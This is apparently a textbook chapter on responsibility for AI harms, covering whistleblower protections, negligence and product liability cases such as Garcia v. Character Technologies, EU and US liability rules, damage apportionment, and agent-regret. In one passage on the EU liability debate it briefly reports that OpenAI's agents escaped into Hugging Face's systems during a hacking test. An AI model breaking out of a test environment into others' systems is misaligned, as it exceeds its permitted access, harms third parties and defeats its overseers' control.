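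Prison can also influence people whom a fine on the company would not affect. In the experiment by McNamara and colleagues, about four in ten professional developers said they would write software that cheats an emissions test. Some of them might answer differently if they knew what had happened to Liang, and an engineer can cite his case when a manager asks for such software.

Engineers may be easier to prosecute than the people who direct them. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and Oliver Schmidt, who was senior to the engineer James Liang, received seven years in prison. The United States charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not normally extradite its citizens outside the EU. A German court did not convict four other former managers and engineers until May 2025. Liang still deserved his punishment, because he was guilty whether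 or not others escaped, but punishing him did not establish what his superiors had known.

### What an employee who objects can do

The easiest way to object is to put the concern in writing. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned in a memo in July 1985 that faulty seals could cause deaths. The night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, he and other engineers argued that it was too cold to go ahead. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. The memo did not prevent the disaster, but it made it very hard for the managers to claim that nobody had foreseen it. A modeller's memo should record the test result, what she recommended and who decided otherwise, and go to someone with the authority to act.

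A modeller can refuse to do the work. Employers in most of the United States can dismiss people for almost any reason, though many states protect an employee who refuses to break the law. Refusing on ethical grounds is riskier. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to testing a liquid medicine because it contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company moved her to other work, and then sued. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled against her in 1980. It accepted that a professional code could sometimes justify a refusal, but found that hers did not clearly forbid the tests. A modeller would have even less to rely on, because her field has few binding rules.

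Resigning ends an employee's own contribution, but it also removes a critic from the company and can be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it. Foreign employees may have even more to lose. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa, which many engineers hold, generally has at most 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

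The remaining option is to report the danger to the authorities. Protection for AI workers who do this improved in 2026, but it is uneven. Since 2 August, the EU's whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, if the person had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true. Commitment 8 of the Code is broader in one respect, because it discourages retaliation against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks, whether or not anyone has broken the law. But the Code is voluntary, and it lists non-retaliation as only one of several examples of a healthy "risk culture", along with an annual reminder of the whistleblower policy and anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns.

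A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced models when they warn the authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the danger must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A modeller who discovers that a cancer app fails on dark skin would have to rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers throughout the United States, including some who report dangers that break no law.

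Employees can also act together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company would find it hard to dismiss hundreds of skilled employees at once, and a person can sign a general appeal without revealing confidential test results. But whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of a particular breach or danger, so they may not protect someone who signs a letter about policy. Signing also does not replace objecting at work, since an employee who signed could still approve an inadequate test.

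### Whether a duty to object is fair

If a modeller could lose her job, her savings and her right to stay in the country by speaking up, it may be unfair to blame her for keeping quiet. The philosopher Richard De George discussed this problem in 1981, using the case of the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He argued that engineers may go public if a product threatens serious harm and they have already reported the danger to their superiors and tried every other channel inside the company. They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince an impartial observer, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

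Few modellers could meet those last two conditions. The test results usually belong to the employer, copying them may break a contract, and nobody can be confident what a newspaper story will achieve. De George's view therefore excuses most modellers who say nothing outside the company. This seems right while the law protects them so poorly. However, his demand for evidence that publicity will work is too strict when many lives are at risk and a regulator could investigate.

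A modeller without legal protection still has duties. Liang might have lost his job by refusing to help, but that risk did not make the fraud acceptable. Refusing to deceive a regulator is less demanding than exposing colleagues who do. A modeller should not falsify a result or sign a statement she believes to be false, even if refusing would harm her. She should also tell her manager about a dangerous result, which is part of her job. A duty to go to the authorities is fair only if the law protects people who do so, including those who are honestly mistaken.

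The firm's share of responsibility also depends on how it treats employees who report problems. If a company dismisses a modeller for reporting that its app misses cancers, her colleagues will probably keep the next bad result to themselves. If someone is harmed as a result, the company cannot reasonably defend itself by saying that nobody told it about the problem.

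## What courts and product liability law ask of developers and deployers

A patient whose cancer the skin app missed can sue a company without first finding out which employee skipped a test. In most countries she can claim for negligence if she shows that the company took less care than it should have. She can also claim under liability for defect if she shows that the app was less safe than it should have been, even if everyone who worked on it was careful.

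### Careless conduct and defective products

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a harm of a foreseeable kind. For skilled work, the practice of the defendant's peers may determine what counts as reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Under it, a defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

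Suppose that more photographs of dark skin would cost the app's developer €60,000, and that without them there is an 80% chance that a patient will suffer a loss of €100,000. P × L is then €80,000, so the developer should buy the photographs. Courts rarely have such figures, and few judges would weigh a life purely in money. But the formula shows why foresight matters in negligence, because a developer with no way of knowing about the risk could not tell that the precaution was worth its price.

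Liability for defective products began with physical goods, such as a bottle that explodes because of a flaw in the glass. Copies of a trained model are usually identical, so claims about AI mostly concern the design or the warnings rather than a flaw in one copy. In many American states, a claimant who challenges a design has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which brings the claim close to negligence. European law relies more on whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect.

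| | Negligence | Liability for defect |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant has to prove | Careless conduct that caused harm | An unsafe product that caused harm |
| Foresight | A reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected a harm of that kind | In the EU, ignorance is a defence only if nobody could have discovered the defect. In the US, the risk in a design usually has to be foreseeable |
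| Control | The defendant could have reduced the risk | The product was already defective when it left the manufacturer's control |
| Who may have to pay | Anyone who was careless, including an employee, a deployer or a user | Whoever makes or supplies the product, which is seldom an employee |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that runs the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, and in May 2025 the judge let most of it continue (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). At this early stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations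 are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim, so the ruling does not establish that anyone did wrong.

The defendants argued that the app was a service and not a product. The judge treated the app's design as a product, but not the ideas in the chatbots' messages. Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of an age check or any way to exclude indecent content, and over the human mannerisms that made the characters seem real. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as speech that the US constitution protects.

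In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a social media case that has since gone to trial, the judge applied a similar distinction and allowed claims about features such as beauty filters. Hilbert reports that the jury awarded damages against Meta and Google. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because its design choices can appear in its words, as when a character insists it is a real person.

#### The later act of someone else

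Someone's later decision can relieve an earlier party of liability, but usually not if the earlier party should have expected it. In 1962, for example, seven young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords decided in 1970 that the government could be liable, because the guards should have expected this. In 1987 it found the retailer Littlewoods not liable after vandals burned down its empty cinema, because the company did not know that anyone had been lighting fires there.

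A developer that has read reports of a particular misuse is in a similar position to the guards. A developer that nobody has told may be in a similar position to Littlewoods, but not if it avoided finding out, as one of the deepfake project's leaders did with his crash reports.

Under Florida law, people normally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person. Garcia's lawyers argued that controlling the app was equivalent to custody, but the judge found no authority for this. Florida also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and is in a position to control it. Garcia alleged that the defendants knew about the app's dangers and released it to the public anyway, and the judge found this sufficient to support such a duty. The duty depended on the same party being able to foresee and control the risk, which is easier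 to show for a company that runs its own chatbot than for one that supplied a model years earlier.

#### Whether a warning would have helped

Garcia also complained that nobody had warned her of the app's dangers. To win on this point, a claimant has to show that the lack of a warning caused the harm, so the claim fails if the claimant already knew of the danger or would not have read the warning. Garcia said she would have stopped her son from using the app had she known.

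American courts generally let drug manufacturers warn the doctor instead of the patient, since the doctor chooses the drug. The developer of the skin-cancer model could likewise argue that warning the clinic is enough. That argument would fail for a chatbot that a child uses alone. Even a clear warning may not protect a company from liability if it could have removed the danger at reasonable cost, because a safer design also protects people who overlook warnings.

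#### Why Google stayed in the case

Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot called LaMDA at Google, and left after the company refused to release it, citing its safety policies. Google did not sell the app, but the judge kept it in the case on two grounds. The first was that Google might have supplied a component. A component's maker is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the resulting product is defective. Garcia alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, and that Google later supplied the computing services the app needed to run. The app's use of similar technology that Google had published would not have been enough.

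The second ground was aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. Google's own employees had researched the danger that people would read too much into a chatbot's words, and the judge thought this could show knowledge. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied having made any part of the app.

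Both grounds could have bad side effects. If safety research can be used to prove that a company knew of a danger, its lawyers may not want the research done. If helping a customer integrate a model creates liability, a developer has a reason to keep its modellers away from customers who need their advice. Negligence law reduces the first problem, because a company may also be liable for dangers it should have looked for. It does less to reduce the second, because a supplier that sells the same model to everyone on the same terms can more easily argue that it took no part in designing the final product.

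#### The founders and the settlement

Garcia alleged that the founders had personally written and designed much of the model. They replied that they had no connection with Florida, so its courts had no power over them. Her lawyers answered that the founders and the company were in effect the same person (an "alter ego"). The judge gave her lawyers time to gather evidence of this and let the founders renew their objection afterwards. Mealey's *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025) reports that the founders did so in August 2025. In December the parties were still arguing about one founder.

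No court decided the question. Duffy reports that a filing on 7 January 2026 announced a settlement with Character.AI, both its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four cases in other states. The terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement.

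Employed modellers would have learned little about their own liability even from a ruling against the founders. The alter-ego argument depends on showing that someone dominated a company and misused its legal form, which a salaried engineer does not do.

### Suppliers and deployers in American law

Some harms from models, such as discrimination in hiring, do not resemble injuries from a faulty product. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and got none of them. He sued Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Anti-discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not his employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California nevertheless let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated some of the work of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025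 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim.

The judge in this case had decided only that the claims could continue. The employers were the deployers, and Workday was their alleged agent. Hilbert overstates the ruling and reverses the roles by writing that a company deploying AI "was held liable" as a principal, meaning someone who acts through an agent. The actual ruling matters more for suppliers, because Workday could not avoid the case by saying that its customers made the hiring decisions if its software was making some of those decisions for them.

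A bill in the US Senate would set rules for the whole country. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. The bill, the US Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), combines negligence with liability for defect. A developer would be liable for:

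- careless design
- careless instructions or warnings
- breaking an express promise about the product
- selling a product that is unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

The word "misused" matters because people often use products in ways their makers did not intend. A chair manufacturer knows that people will stand on its chairs to change light bulbs. A developer whose terms forbid medical advice knows that users will ask its chatbot about their symptoms, and under the bill those terms alone would not protect the developer. Developers would not have to warn about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18.

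Deployers would have a much narrower duty. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system, or intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. Otherwise it could leave the case, unless the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The deployer would then be liable in the developer's place. This protects a small firm that uses a product as directed. But a clinic that carelessly used the skin app on patients quite unlike those in the test photographs would not be misusing it intentionally, so a patient would have to rely on state law to recover damages from the clinic.

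Read literally, the bill could also make a salaried modeller liable for a defect even if they had taken "all possible care", because its definition of a developer includes a person who designs or codes an AI product, and its definition of a person includes individuals. The sponsors speak only of companies, so an exemption for employees would fit their purpose. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it, and Durbin will no longer be a senator.

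### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not mention software. The new Directive states that software is a product, and its introduction describes developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*.

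A manufacturer can be a person as well as a company, so a freelance statistician who sells a model to clinics is liable if it is defective and injures someone, however carefully she worked. A modeller who builds the same model as an employee has a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it did not put on the market or into service, and her employer did that.

#### Updates and modifications

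Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This defence no longer works if the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. If a chatbot becomes dangerous after an update in its third year, its developer cannot escape liability by showing that the first version was safe.

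When a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, it may lose control of the model, in which case it is liable only for defects that already existed. A developer could thus reduce its later liability by giving up the ability to correct its model. Wolf and colleagues proposed nearly the opposite, that programmers with less control over users should have more responsibility. The Directive limits this reduction in liability, because courts also consider foreseeable uses when they judge whether the product was safe at release.

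Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes its manufacturer. Unless product safety rules define the term differently, a substantial modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change the hazard or increase the risk. If the clinic's own data scientist retrained the skin app to detect infections, the clinic could become the manufacturer. It would not be liable for defects in parts the retraining had not affected.

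#### Components and other people's mistakes

In the skin-cancer example, the adapter is the manufacturer of the app, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, a patient can claim the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished app. The adapter caused the share of cancers found on dark skin to fall from 70% to 60%, and the defence might cover that fall, but it would not cover the original 70%.

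A mistake by the clinic would not reduce what the companies owe the patient, though her own carelessness might. A company also cannot use its terms to exclude its liability to her, which removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. A company that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to reclaim from that firm any compensation it pays, but the patient can still sue either of them.

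#### What the claimant has to prove

The patient still has to prove that the app was defective and that this caused her harm. Few patients could do so by examining a neural network, so the Directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume a defect if the company does not comply, if the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if there was an obvious malfunction. Once a defect is established, the court will presume that it caused any harm typical of such a defect.

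If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption. A missed cancer is not an obvious malfunction, because even a good test misses some cancers. But if the developer's files showed 95% on light skin and 70% on dark, a dark-skinned patient would have strong evidence of a defect.

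The company can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is the Directive's version of the excuse that the harm could not be foreseen, and it is narrow. What the company's own modellers knew is irrelevant. The defence would fail for the gap between light and dark skin, which was easy to find by splitting the test results by skin tone. It might succeed for an entirely new kind of failure, but the manufacturer has to keep up with new knowledge for as long as it controls the product. Member states may remove the defence, subject to conditions.

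#### Who and what the Directive leaves out

Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. This would protect most volunteers on the deepfake project, but not a company that built their code into a product. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its paid services is probably acting commercially, since a free supply can still be commercial, but courts may have to decide this.

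Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for work. They can also claim for losses that follow from these, such as lost wages. But a job applicant whom a recruitment model ranked too low, or a borrower whom a bank refused, has suffered none of these harms. The Directive's help with evidence is therefore useless to them, and they have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

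### When an adapter or deployer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A different organisation takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially. It also takes on those duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as an employer would by using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

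The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a separate test for general-purpose models. A developer who adapts one normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few adaptations use close to that much.

These roles also affect compensation, because breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption of defect. But according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, claimants will have to look for breaches of other safety rules.

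In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. It could have helped the rejected job applicant. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify EU law.

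The dispute returned to the European Parliament in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. The division does not strictly follow party lines. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute named the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

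Much of the debate stems from a hacking test in which OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face's systems, and that incident supports van Sparrentak's position. The new Directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is a company and its losses were not of the kinds covered. Kokalari's answer does not address this, because fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, not the victim. But Hugging Face could still claim under national negligence law, so the argument is about how easy such claims should be.

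### Google's summaries and Air Canada's chatbot

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, from making false statements that linked a publisher to subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that an ordinary search engine is liable in Germany only after someone notifies it of a clear violation. The court instead treated Google as directly liable because the summaries contained claims that were not on the pages they cited, and because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms.

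The court found that Google could not rely on users to check the summaries and could have compared them with their sources. According to PPC Land's *google loses host privilege for ai overviews on three grounds in munich*, Google failed to do so even after the publisher complained by letter, by email and through Google's own form.

It is premature to conclude, as Vetrugno does, that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. The order is preliminary, and Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* mentions a surgeon whose similar claim failed, although the court in that case accepted that Google could be liable in principle. More importantly, the publisher won an order to stop, for which German law does not require fault.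 It is reasonable to make whoever controls a system stop it from repeating a falsehood, even if nobody could have foreseen the error, but making Google pay damages would raise further questions.

Air Canada deployed a chatbot that promised a customer a discount, which the airline later refused. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recounts that the airline called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. The customer did not have to find out who had trained the model, and could not have been expected to.

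### Dividing the damages

Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in lawsuits about social media and AI, thinks existing law can handle most of these cases if courts trace the human decisions behind a system. He sorts those decisions into five layers, which the table applies to an invented case. A customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot whether she can take a painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot says yes, she bleeds severely, and her losses come to €100,000.

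| Layer | Decisions it covers | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the model learns to aim for | The developer rewarded answers that testers found helpful, even if they were overconfident |
| 1. Training and alignment | The data, structure and corrections | The developer used few examples of dangerous drug combinations |
| 2. Deployment | The purpose, audience and safeguards | The pharmacy did not connect the chatbot to a database of drug combinations |
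| 3. Use | The user's requests | The customer asked a clear question, but had not read the leaflet that came with the painkiller |
| 4. Care after deployment | Noticing harm and responding to it | The pharmacy ignored three complaints about similar answers |

Hilbert would ask three questions about each layer. The first, attribution, is whether the decision was the party's own and what the party knew or should have known. In this case, the developer and the pharmacy both knew that chatbots make mistakes about medicines. The second, causation, is whether the decision contributed to the harm and whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. The third, apportionment, is how large a share each party should bear.

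Suppose experts find that the chatbot approves 20 of every 1,000 dangerous combinations that customers ask about. Better training alone would have reduced this to 8, preventing 12 wrong answers, and the database alone would have reduced it to 2, preventing 18. Both together would have reduced it to 0.8. Dividing responsibility in proportion to the wrong answers each measure alone would have prevented gives the developer 40% and the pharmacy 60%.

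But the two precautions overlap, since their separate totals of 12 and 18 add up to 30, and there were only 20 wrong answers to prevent. Another method averages the number of wrong answers each precaution prevents when it is added first and when it is added second. Better training prevents 12 if it comes first and 1.2 if the database is already there, an average of 6.6. The database prevents 18 if it comes first and 7.2 if it comes second, an average of 12.6. By this method, the developer's share is about 34% and the pharmacy's 66%.

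Neither calculation includes the customer. Reading the leaflet would have protected her from all 20 wrong answers, so if a court treated that as a precaution like the companies', the proportions would be 12 to 18 to 20, and she would bear the largest share. That seems unfair because the pharmacy had invited her to ask the chatbot, so a court might settle on 10% for her share.

| Method | Developer | Pharmacy | Customer |
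|---|---|---|---|
| Count the customer like the companies | €24,000 | €36,000 | €40,000 |
| Set her share at 10%, and divide the rest by what each precaution achieves alone | €36,000 | €54,000 | €10,000 |
| Set her share at 10%, and divide the rest by average effect | €31,000 | €59,000 | €10,000 |

The customer's 10% is a judgement about how far people may trust a pharmacy's chatbot, and another judge could choose zero or 20%. The choice between the other two methods, which moves €5,000 from one company to the other, is also a judgement. Hilbert accepts this, writing that the layers affect one another and that courts divide shares by a rule instead of reading them off as probabilities. His layers are therefore a good checklist of whose decisions to examine, but not a way to calculate each party's share.

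The company is also liable for the developer's share. Hilbert's table of layers lists investors, developers, deployers and users, but does not separate a company from its staff. A modeller who had found and reported the 20 errors in 1,000 would bear little responsibility, although her report might increase her employer's share.

Hilbert identifies four gaps in existing law. The first is that each firm's share is hard to prove when several built the system. One of his models is the American law on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor has to show that its share should be smaller. He also mentions pooled funds and, for the riskiest activities, liability even without a defect. The second is that fault inside an opaque model is hard to prove, so he suggests presuming a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. This would help claimants more than the EU's presumptions,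 which usually require some further evidence.

The third gap is harm that emerges after release, since product liability traditionally depends on a product's condition when it was sold. The EU has partly closed this gap by making manufacturers liable for software for as long as they control it. The last gap is that lawsuits are slow. Garcia's case took nearly 15 months to reach a settlement, and by then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chats. Hilbert would like a specialised regulator that could require approval before the riskiest systems are sold. Such a regulator might have acted before any child was harmed, but unless it could also award compensation, families like Garcia's would still have to sue.

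## Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the modellers of the skin-cancer app gather photographs of every skin tone, test the app thoroughly and report the results honestly. The app still clears a patient whose tumour is so rare that no collection of photographs contains one like it. Nobody was careless, and a court might well find the app as safe as anyone could expect. Yet it would be strange if the modeller who trained it heard about the patient and acted as though the news had nothing to do with her.

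### Agent-regret

In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab will regret the child's death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, a feeling Williams called agent-regret. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that he was not to blame, but they would have doubts about him if he agreed immediately and thought no more about it.

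Williams suggested a way to find out what paying the family would mean to the driver. The driver feels agent-regret if he would still want to do something for them himself after hearing that an insurer had already paid. If that news would end his unease, he sees compensation only as a fair way to cover a cost. Williams did not say that the driver deserves blame, or even that he owes the family money.

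A simpler reason to distrust a driver who recovers too quickly may be that he probably hasn't checked whether he could have braked sooner. This applies even more to a modeller, who can seldom know that she was blameless until someone has checked the data and the tests. But even if an inquiry cleared her, most people would expect her to be willing to talk to the patient. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that other people should also find ways other than blame to respond to someone who has caused harm without being at fault.

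### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, uses Williams's driver in an argument about people who design computer systems. He accepts that there may be a responsibility gap, but points out that people often answer for things they did not do, which he calls vicarious responsibility. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. Parents who only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

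He explains this by what he calls moral entanglement. A person is morally entangled with someone or something if it is unclear where her agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. A modeller chooses the data, decides what to reward, adjusts the settings and judges when training is complete, so her decisions are hard to separate from what the model does later. She is also often the person best placed to anticipate harm and correct it. The same connection entitles her to some credit when the model does good.

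In Goetze's view, an entangled person takes on some of the duties that a guilty person would have. For computing professionals, these include explaining what happened, apologising, compensating people where possible, and changing both the system and the way they build systems. The table applies these duties to the case of the patient with the rare tumour.

| Response | What the modeller can do | What only her employer can do |
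|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Find out why the app gave the tumour a low score, and describe it in plain words | Give the explanation and the test records to the patient |
| Apology | Say that she is sorry about what happened, without saying that she was careless | Apologise for the product, and let staff speak to the patient |
| Repair | Search for other patients with similar tumours whom the app cleared | Pay for treatment, and ask clinics to recall those patients |
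| Change of practice | Add the case to the tests and the documentation | Suspend the app, or pay for a regular search for rare cases |

A company's lawyers may forbid her to contact the patient, because an apology can sound like an admission of fault, so she may owe the patient a response she is not free to give. She can still give the explanation to her employer, which then has no good reason to withhold it from the patient.

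Goetze's way of measuring entanglement is less convincing. He says the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their country. But if two modellers did equal work on the app, one because it was her life's ambition and the other for the salary, the first would owe the patient more. It seems fairer to measure the duty by how much each contributed and what each can do to help now.

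Grodzinsky and colleagues, who developed the Software Responsibility Attribution System, adopt Goetze's terms but worry that developers will use them as an excuse. They insist that developers have a duty to anticipate problems carefully before release and to reduce the risks, and that anyone who neglects this duty is more directly responsible than "vicarious" implies. In their example, a programmer who writes software for hijacking heart pacemakers is directly to blame for the deaths if someone else uses it in a program for assassinations. By contrast, a volunteer who works on open-source machine-learning software that someone later uses harmfully may be only vicariously responsible.

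Their objection also means that a modeller cannot claim at the outset that her responsibility is only vicarious. That depends on whether she took proper care, which someone has to check first.

### Full responsibility for everyone involved

In 2023 a fault in an open-source library, a package of ready-made code, let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had fixed the problem and felt "awful about this". Grodzinsky and colleagues think that by naming the library he implied that its authors, not OpenAI, were responsible. This may be a little harsh, because explaining a fault includes saying where it was. But OpenAI had chosen the library and put it into a product, so it had more to answer for than the library's authors.

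How much the authors have to answer for depends on the theory. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, gives the most demanding answer. He is concerned with harms that arise when many actions combine, each of them neither good nor bad in itself. Anyone who looks for a bad intention behind such a harm will find none, and everyone escapes responsibility. Floridi proposes the following procedure instead:

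1. Identify the harm.
2. Identify the network of people and other agents that caused it.
3. Treat every one of them as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended.
4. Use rules, incentives or social pressure to change what they do.
5. Repeat this until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi's default of holding everyone responsible does not apply to someone who shows that she had no involvement, and others may bear a smaller share of the responsibility. He aims to prevent harm rather than punish people. If everyone knows beforehand that they will all have to answer for the result, more of them will call for caution.

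He illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. The law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, and in 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that if a third joins them, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily put it right. In 1931 the same court had considered a case about a river where up to three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth tied up alongside, only the fourth was responsible, because it could move far more easily than the others.

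A volunteer might rewrite twelve lines of a library like the one ChatGPT used. Her lines are harmless until someone else changes another part of the code two years later, and together the two changes leak people's data. She has never heard of the company that runs the product. By default she is as responsible as that company, and she cannot show that she had no involvement, because her lines were part of the code that failed. The ruling about the boats suggests excusing her, since she could not test or alter the company's copy. That is the right result, but it comes from the exception to the default, which itself only required her to defend herself.

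If 10,000 products use a library, Floridi's rule makes a volunteer who contributes to it fully responsible by default for the harm that her code helps to cause in any of them, so she might often have to answer for harm. Floridi concedes that the rule could make people too cautious or make them leave, and he suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks. But an unpaid volunteer can leave very easily, and the products would then depend on code that nobody maintains. Contributors to a library also may not know who else is in their network, whereas the cyclists could see one another and shout at the third to drop back.

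Floridi calls the third step "back propagation", after the method for training neural networks. That method, however, does not treat every part of a network alike. It changes each weight, w, as follows:

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

E is the network's error, η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and ∂E/∂w is the amount by which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. If ∂E/∂w is 0.5 for one weight and 0.001 for another, training changes the first 500 times as much as the second, and it doesn't change a weight that made no difference. The comparison therefore supports responsibility in proportion to a person's effect on the outcome. Floridi mentions a similar refinement, in which people's shares depend on how well they could have avoided the harm. This would work better as the main rule. The volunteer's share would be tiny, but if someone told her about the leak, it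 would be reasonable to ask her to explain her twelve lines.

### Strict liability for an activity

The law sometimes makes people pay for harm that was not their fault, but it is more selective than Floridi about who pays. In the 1860s an English mill owner, John Rylands, hired competent engineers to build a reservoir. The water broke through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in 1868 the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought the water on to his land for his own benefit.

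American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting with dynamite. They generally ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a serious and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. If both are true, whoever carries it out is liable for the resulting harm, whatever precautions they took. The claimant has to show only that the activity caused the harm, for example that blasting at a quarry broke her windows. Liability for defect, including the version in the AI LEAD Act, also requires her to show that something was wrong with a product.

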